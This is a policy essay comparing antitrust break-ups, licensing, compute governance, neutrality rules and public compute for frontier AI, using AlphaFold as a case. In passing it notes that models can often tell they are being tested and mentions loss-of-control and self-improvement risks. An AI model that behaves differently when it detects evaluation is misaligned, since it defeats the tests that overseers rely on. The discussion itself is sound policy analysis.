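AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows what a rich parent company can add. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into part of that shape. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. In 2020 its second version did so well in an international contest that the organisers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

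Taxpayers paid for much of the data used to train AlphaFold, which learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over several decades and placed in a free public database. Google paid most of the other costs. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it.

AlphaFold's final training run would have cost roughly $34,000 at list prices. DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature* describes using 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about 11 days, and the list price was about $8 an hour for eight cores (16 × $8 × 264 hours). Earlier experiments must have cost far more, but many universities could have paid for the final run. It was much harder for them to keep a large team of engineers and biologists on one problem for years. Even so, David Baker's group at the University of Washington came close to AlphaFold's accuracy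 in 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its approach.

DeepMind gave away the second version of AlphaFold, and by 2022 it and a European research institute had published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024 it put more restrictions on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. By then Google's parent had a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, that could profit from the system. DeepMind at first offered outsiders only a website with limited uses, and when it released the code six months later, it prohibited commercial use. Other groups soon built similar models, and researchers at MIT allowed commercial use of theirs, Boltz-1. The parent company's money had helped most in developing the technology, and competition then helped make it more widely available.

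Spinning off DeepMind from Google in the late 2010s would have put its scientific research at the greatest risk. An independent DeepMind would have needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year from investors, and it might have dropped protein folding or charged for the results. A spin-off now would be less risky because DeepMind could earn money from Gemini, but long-term science would have to compete with Gemini for funds.

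Vertical separation of DeepMind from Google would have added little to AlphaFold's costs, since the final run needed little computing power. It would raise the cost of large general models much more, because DeepMind would have to pay market prices for Google's chips. If a court split OpenAI in two, both halves could afford many projects of AlphaFold's size and might choose different ones, though each would be under pressure to cut the work furthest from earning revenue. Selling Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic would hardly affect research like AlphaFold.

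None of these changes would affect the slowest part of drug development, which is the years of clinical trials. About nine in ten molecules that enter trials fail. Cheaper or better AI can shorten the search for a promising molecule and perhaps improve its chances, but a one-year delay in an AI model would matter much less to patients than a one-year delay in the trials.

### When useful progress is also dangerous

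If a horizontal break-up led labs to release better general models sooner, it would bring forward both the benefits and the dangers that depend on the same general abilities. A model that reasons better about biology can help people design both vaccines and weapons. A model that writes better software can help attackers find weaknesses and speed up work on its own successor.

A narrow system such as AlphaFold is different, because improving its predictions doesn't make other AI systems better at hacking or planning. Narrow systems can still be misused. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported reversing the part of their drug-discovery software that penalised toxic molecules. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. More competition among makers of such tools could therefore increase the risk of misuse even if frontier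 models didn't improve.

Wider use of an existing model usually adds less danger than a more capable model. If 10,000 more clinics use the same model to read scans, the model gains no new abilities, although the clinics' fees may help pay for its successor. Someone who wants slower frontier development but quick medical benefits should therefore prefer measures that make existing models cheaper and more dependable to build on, as long as those measures keep safeguards in place. A horizontal break-up suits that goal poorly because it adds a company whose main business is training the next model.

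The answer could change if governments limited the pace of frontier development. Labs that couldn't get ahead of their rivals by training a much better model would have more reason to compete on price, reliability and applications. A break-up might then bring more of the benefits that followed the division of AT&T, with less of the added danger.

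## Would compute rules, licensing or neutrality rules work better?

A break-up changes who owns AI companies, but a government can also regulate what they do. It can require permission before a company trains or releases certain models (licensing), regulate the chips that models need (compute governance), or make developers treat all their customers alike (a neutrality rule). It can also block mergers and give researchers public computing power. Licensing and compute rules address severe accidents more directly than a break-up does, while a neutrality rule mainly helps companies that build on other companies' models. None of these measures would do much to weaken a lab already far ahead.

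### Testing a model before its release

The best-known early case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors published in July 2023. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that models can spread through theft or copying. It proposes official safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for frontier developers, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results, and monitor for problems afterwards.

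In June 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading lab, called for similar binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes mandatory tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three dangers. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. The tester could be an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

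He previously favoured laws that only required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which tests would be useful. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to regulate. He would limit the blocking power to the four risks and wants protection against political favouritism. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows why a lab might worry about such favouritism.

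A licence can reduce racing by making a rushed release less profitable. Suppose a lab earns an extra $500 million if it releases a model a month early and the model passes its tests, but loses $1.5 billion if the model fails and has to stay off the market. Rushing pays only if the chance of failure is below one in four. The effect therefore depends on how often the tests catch rushed models. If examiners caught only one in ten, the lab would still expect to gain $300 million by rushing.

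Private testers could undermine the system by competing to be lenient, as New York's garages did. Government testers avoid that problem but take longer to hire. A release licence also doesn't cover models that a lab keeps for its own use. In November Amodei outlined a broader law that would place evaluators inside each lab, limit the pace of development, and set a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

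Licensing needn't slow useful applications much if it applies only to the most capable general models. In his June essay, Amodei worries more that regulators in medicine will delay AI's benefits than that they will miss its risks. A drug usually takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He suggests that regulators set standards now for accepting AI predictions in place of some experiments, such as certain animal tests for toxicity. If that worked, it would probably help patients more than any change in lab ownership.

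### American rules are still mostly voluntary

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, creates a voluntary review in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified measure of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

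Trump had rejected an earlier draft of the order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly objected, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final version was narrower and built on existing practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already given models to the Commerce Department for security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

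The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary. It includes internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise the same antitrust problems as any agreement between competitors.

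*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord mentions that laws might follow. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

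Officials have used stronger powers in individual cases, such as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. A licensing law could give them a regular procedure and give companies a right of appeal. Several members of Congress have proposed laws that would go some way towards this:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, notes that the very largest would also need continuing assessments by outside auditors. The government would license the auditors.
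- A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Senate negotiators were drafting a law in September that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.
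- The SAFE AI Act would combine safety frameworks and incident reports with fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Its three sponsors, from both parties, had published only an outline by 19 November, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The Senate draft would override state AI laws, while the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter ones. That disagreement has held up federal legislation for years and could do so again.

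### Would licences protect the largest companies?

In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, a large lab supports strict rules because it can afford to follow them and its smaller rivals can't. When Amodei published his licensing plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would again accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

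The economic concern is reasonable. If compliance costs $100 million a year, it takes up 1% of a large lab's $10 billion budget but 10% of a smaller lab's $1 billion budget. But a company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public, so Anthropic's commercial interest isn't evidence of whether the tests are worth having. Licences protect existing companies most when a government limits how many it issues, as New York City does with taxi medallions, and the proposals above don't cap the number of AI developers.

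Legislators can also exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, of which a training run might achieve 40%. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $140 million, and most start-ups never train anything close to that size.

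The bill also places more duties on larger companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Thresholds are less helpful to a company that is about to reach the frontier. Such a challenger puts the most pressure on the leaders, but it would have to start following the rules just as it was trying to catch up. Exempting it would be risky, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its developer's revenue. It might be better to apply the same tests to every frontier model and have the government pay for a small company's first few tests.

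The voluntary review shows how a safety rule can favour large companies even when it doesn't require a licence. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. The government then decided not to publish it and to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or who would get early access to them. A small lab can't easily prepare for a test whose threshold is secret. Officials have good reason to hide details that would help hackers, but they could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and a way to appeal.

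### Rules on chips

Compute governance relies on large AI models needing a lot of equipment. A government can't easily tell who is writing a clever algorithm, but it can more easily detect 32,000 advanced chips, which fill a large building and use a lot of electricity. Officials can also count chips and withhold them, and production of the best ones depends on a few companies: Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the chips' smallest features.

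Reporting is the mildest form of control. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their safety tests and about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still has a compute threshold, a lower one of 10²⁵ calculations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

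A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the compute in two years. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep covering models of that ability, which would bring in more companies, or leave it unchanged and concentrate on new dangers at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department adjust its threshold. Training compute also becomes a worse guide to danger if developers improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer or by training it to copy a larger model's abilities.

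Governments can also control who gets chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times and now permits some sales. Chinese labs could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

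Export controls slow foreign labs that a US break-up order couldn't reach, so they could make a break-up or a slowdown in the US less risky for the American lead in AI. They don't reduce racing among American labs, and they may strengthen China's motive to develop its own chips.

A government could also cap the compute any lab uses for a single training run, or tax compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, studies compute prices. In its model, competing developers divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster.

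They found that when competitors are similar, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance depends on resources more strongly than safety does. Suppose every lab halves its compute and splits the rest between performance and safety in the same proportions as before. If performance rises with compute to the power of 0.8 and safety to the power of 0.3, performance falls to 57% of its old level and safety only to 81%. If the powers are swapped, safety falls further than performance. Nobody has measured these powers reliably, so the effect of a compute tax on safety is uncertain.

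If DeepMind were spun off from Google and had to pay market prices for chips, its safety work might shrink faster than its models' abilities. To prevent this, a court could require Google to reserve some cheap compute for safety research.

Jensen and his co-authors also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer could make a disaster as unlikely as the government wanted, because a developer with a big lead can be careful and still stay ahead. But such a subsidy would also give that company enormous power. Subsidizing a developer that was only a little more careful than its rivals often made things worse, so the policy requires the government to correctly identify a lab that is much safer than the others.

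Compute rules are easier to enforce when few companies own the chips. The five largest owners held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inspectors could see most of it by dealing with five companies. Vertical separation could increase the number of large owners. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft each had to split its cloud business from its AI model business, and the new model companies kept some data centres, five large owners would become eight. Labs that no longer trusted their suppliers might also build more data centres themselves.

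The conflict is probably manageable, because eight owners are still few and separation would make the cloud companies' records more trustworthy. The AI Now Institute's proposal to bar big technology companies from owning data centres would be harder to combine with compute rules, since it could spread the chips among many more owners. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring anyone with more than a certain number of chips to register them, whatever other business they are in.

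### Equal treatment for customers

After a horizontal break-up, a developer could still sell its model to companies whose products compete with its own. A neutrality rule addresses this conflict of interest. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) draft such a law in *AI Neutrality*. It would bar a model provider from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. The provider would have to treat its own applications, and those of companies it had invested in, the same as everyone else's.

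Neutrality rules are an old idea. English courts have required innkeepers to serve travellers fairly since at least the fourteenth century, and American law has put similar duties on railways, banks and telephone companies. "Net neutrality" rules applied the principle to internet providers. A neutrality rule for AI would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf on the grounds that OpenAI might buy it. A developer could still charge more for a faster service, as long as similar customers could buy it on the same terms.

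The draft would also bar a provider from favouring its partners when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. The provider would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service. The ban on favouring partners responds to a case in which the FTC found that a cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI developer. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over Harvey's competitors.

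Fair access makes it less risky to build an application. In the earlier medical example, cutting the chance of losing the supplier from 40% to 10% would raise the start-up's expected revenue from $18 million to $27 million, enough to cover its $20 million cost. No court would have to divide a company, and the supplier would still have the money to train its next model.

Neutrality rules do little directly for safety. They might slightly weaken the race between developers, because being first is worth less if the leader can't reserve its best model for its own products. But developers could avoid the rules by not selling access to a new model and using it only in their own applications or to speed up their own research. Outside companies would then lose access instead of gaining it.

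The rule could also conflict with safety measures. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a group of trusted partners, and a rejected customer might challenge that kind of unequal treatment. Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for illegal activity, hostile states, fraud and security risks. However, their sample text on security risks says that nothing in the law *requires* a provider to protect against malicious activity, when they presumably meant that nothing *prevents* a provider from doing so. A final law should state that a developer may restrict a dangerous model if it applies the same published safety criteria to everyone, including its investors.

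No such neutrality law exists yet. Congress could pass one, the FTC could try to write a rule under its power over unfair competition, a court could impose neutrality as an antitrust remedy, or companies could adopt it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer legislation because an FTC rule would certainly be challenged in court, antitrust cases would deal with one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to limit themselves. Congress has already failed to pass a broader bill against large platforms that favour their own products.

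### Merger control and public computing power

Merger control can prevent some concentration that might otherwise call for a break-up. If Google bought Anthropic, for example, the concentration index for the model market would rise by 2 × 40 × 21, or 1,680 points, based on Menlo's figures. American guidelines treat a rise of more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market as a strong sign of harm. Blocking a merger is much easier than separating two companies after they have combined their staff and computer systems.

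Merger law doesn't stop a company from growing without buying others, which is mainly how OpenAI and Anthropic became large. Companies can also hire a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. After OpenAI's $3 billion deal for Windsurf fell through, Google hired the start-up's chief executive and other staff in a deal worth $2.4 billion, and another company bought what was left. For merger law to be effective, enforcers would need to review hiring deals like Google's as mergers.

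Strict merger control can also hinder safety. Two labs that wanted to merge to stop racing each other would face the same objections as two that wanted to raise prices. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, and that help could face similar objections if it amounted to a merger. Legislators could allow safety as a defence, but companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the safety benefits.

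Public computing power would add capacity outside the large companies. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource for American researchers. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024. The proposed budget is about $430 million a year, or 1.4% of the roughly $30 billion a year that Anthropic has promised to spend with Google and Amazon.

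That isn't enough to train a rival to the leading models, but it could pay for a lot of useful science. A tenth of one year's budget would cover more than 1,000 runs as large as AlphaFold's final one. The budget could also let independent researchers test AI safety without asking a developer for credits. A much larger public programme could build frontier models, but it would add a competitor to the race unless the government told it to put caution first.

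Some antimonopoly scholars call the AI industry an "AI octopus", an image cartoonists once used for Standard Oil. A few companies operate across chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and they are often one another's suppliers, customers, investors and competitors. A single remedy leaves most of these links in place, so these scholars tend to favour several at once, such as separation, neutrality rules and public alternatives. Their diagnosis seems right, but it concerns market power, and cutting every link could still leave several independent labs racing to build dangerous models.

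### Comparing the tools

The table compares each measure, taken alone, with the present situation. "Helps" and "harms" refer to the aim at the top of the column.

| Measure | Less racing | More safety capacity | Easier supervision | Less private power | Wider useful innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal break-up | Harms, slightly with today's four leaders | Harms | Mixed: one more lab to inspect and compare | Helps if one lab is far ahead | Uncertain |
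| Lab spin-off | Harms if the parent builds a new lab | Harms at first | Mixed | Helps a little | Puts long-term science at risk |
| Vertical separation | Little effect | Depends on who keeps the money and chips | Better records but more chip owners | Helps | Helps suppliers' rivals but may raise labs' costs |
| Unwinding | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
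| Licensing and mandatory tests | Helps if the tests are good | Helps by making labs pay for it | Helps | Limits labs but gives the state more power | Small delay for frontier models |
| Compute rules | Helps if they limit training runs | Uncertain | Helps | Depends on who controls the limit | Little effect on small models |
| Neutrality rule | Helps slightly | Little effect | Helps a little through published policies | Helps application makers | Helps |
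| Merger control | May block mergers that would remove a rival | Little effect | Little effect | Stops growth by purchase | Helps |
| Public compute | Little effect unless it trains frontier models | Helps outside researchers | Helps the government build expertise | Helps a little | Helps |

The entries in the table are not equally certain. We know a fair amount about neutrality rules and patents from other industries, but nobody has yet run a licensing system for frontier AI. The condition in "Helps if the tests are good" is hard to meet when models can often tell that they are being tested. The measures also interact, so a combination can work better or worse than their separate effects suggest.

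### Two packages

Suppose Congress requires a licence for every frontier model, and a court splits OpenAI into two competing labs. The licence could prevent some of the extra racing that the split would cause, and the split would give the regulator another lab for comparison. In the earlier example, where each lab had a 2% risk of causing a disaster, going from five labs to six raised the combined risk from 9.6% to 11.4%. Licensing would have to cut every lab's risk by about a sixth to offset the risk added by the new lab. If it cut each lab's risk by a quarter, to 1.5%, the combined risk would be 8.7% with the split and 7.3% without it.

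Breaking up a lab and requiring licences also work against each other financially. In the hypothetical company that spent 10% of its budget on safety, each half had to spend 16% of its own budget to do the same work. If a licence added $200 million of fixed costs per company, the share would rise to 12% for the undivided company and 20% for each half. A licence is therefore harder to afford after a split, and an expensive one makes it more likely that one half will fail or sell itself to a competitor.

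Badly chosen thresholds could let companies created by a breakup escape the rules. If the strictest duties applied to developers that spent more than $8 billion a year on research, and a court split a lab that spent $12 billion into two equal companies, neither would have to meet those duties, although both would have the original lab's model. Congress could avoid this by basing the duties on what a model can do, or by counting the successors as one company for a few years.

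In this package, the licensing law could also take effect years before a contested break-up, and the regulator might find before the split happened that licensing was enough.

The alternative is to leave the labs whole and combine licensing with a neutrality rule. This keeps safety teams together, adds no competitor, and protects the companies that turn models into useful products. It would also be quicker, since it needs an act of Congress but not an antitrust case. When there are several strong labs, it looks better than the first package on most of the five aims.

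A neutrality rule would work much less well if one lab pulled far ahead, because a monopolist could comply by charging everyone the same high price. Suppose a model costs $2 to run and the developer charges every application $10 for it, including its own. An independent application that charges $12 and has $3 of other costs loses $1 on each sale. The developer's own application, with the same price and costs, also loses $1 on paper, but the developer makes $8 on the model and so comes out $7 ahead. The independent company eventually closes even though the developer has followed the rule. A regulator could prevent this by setting the model's price, as regulators do for electricity, or by separating the two businesses.

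A dominant lab would also be harder to regulate, because officials couldn't check its claims against a rival's and couldn't easily do without its model. The neutrality rule would give application makers a right to use the monopolist's product, but it would not create a competing lab. In that situation, a horizontal break-up would help most, if it came in time.

The second package is easier to reverse. Congress can amend a licensing threshold or repeal a neutrality rule that does more harm than good, but it can't easily reassemble a company whose researchers have left and whose halves have signed separate contracts. Regulating first also leaves a break-up available later, provided that enforcers keep monitoring market shares, block mergers that would entrench the leader, and bring a case before the leader becomes too useful to challenge.
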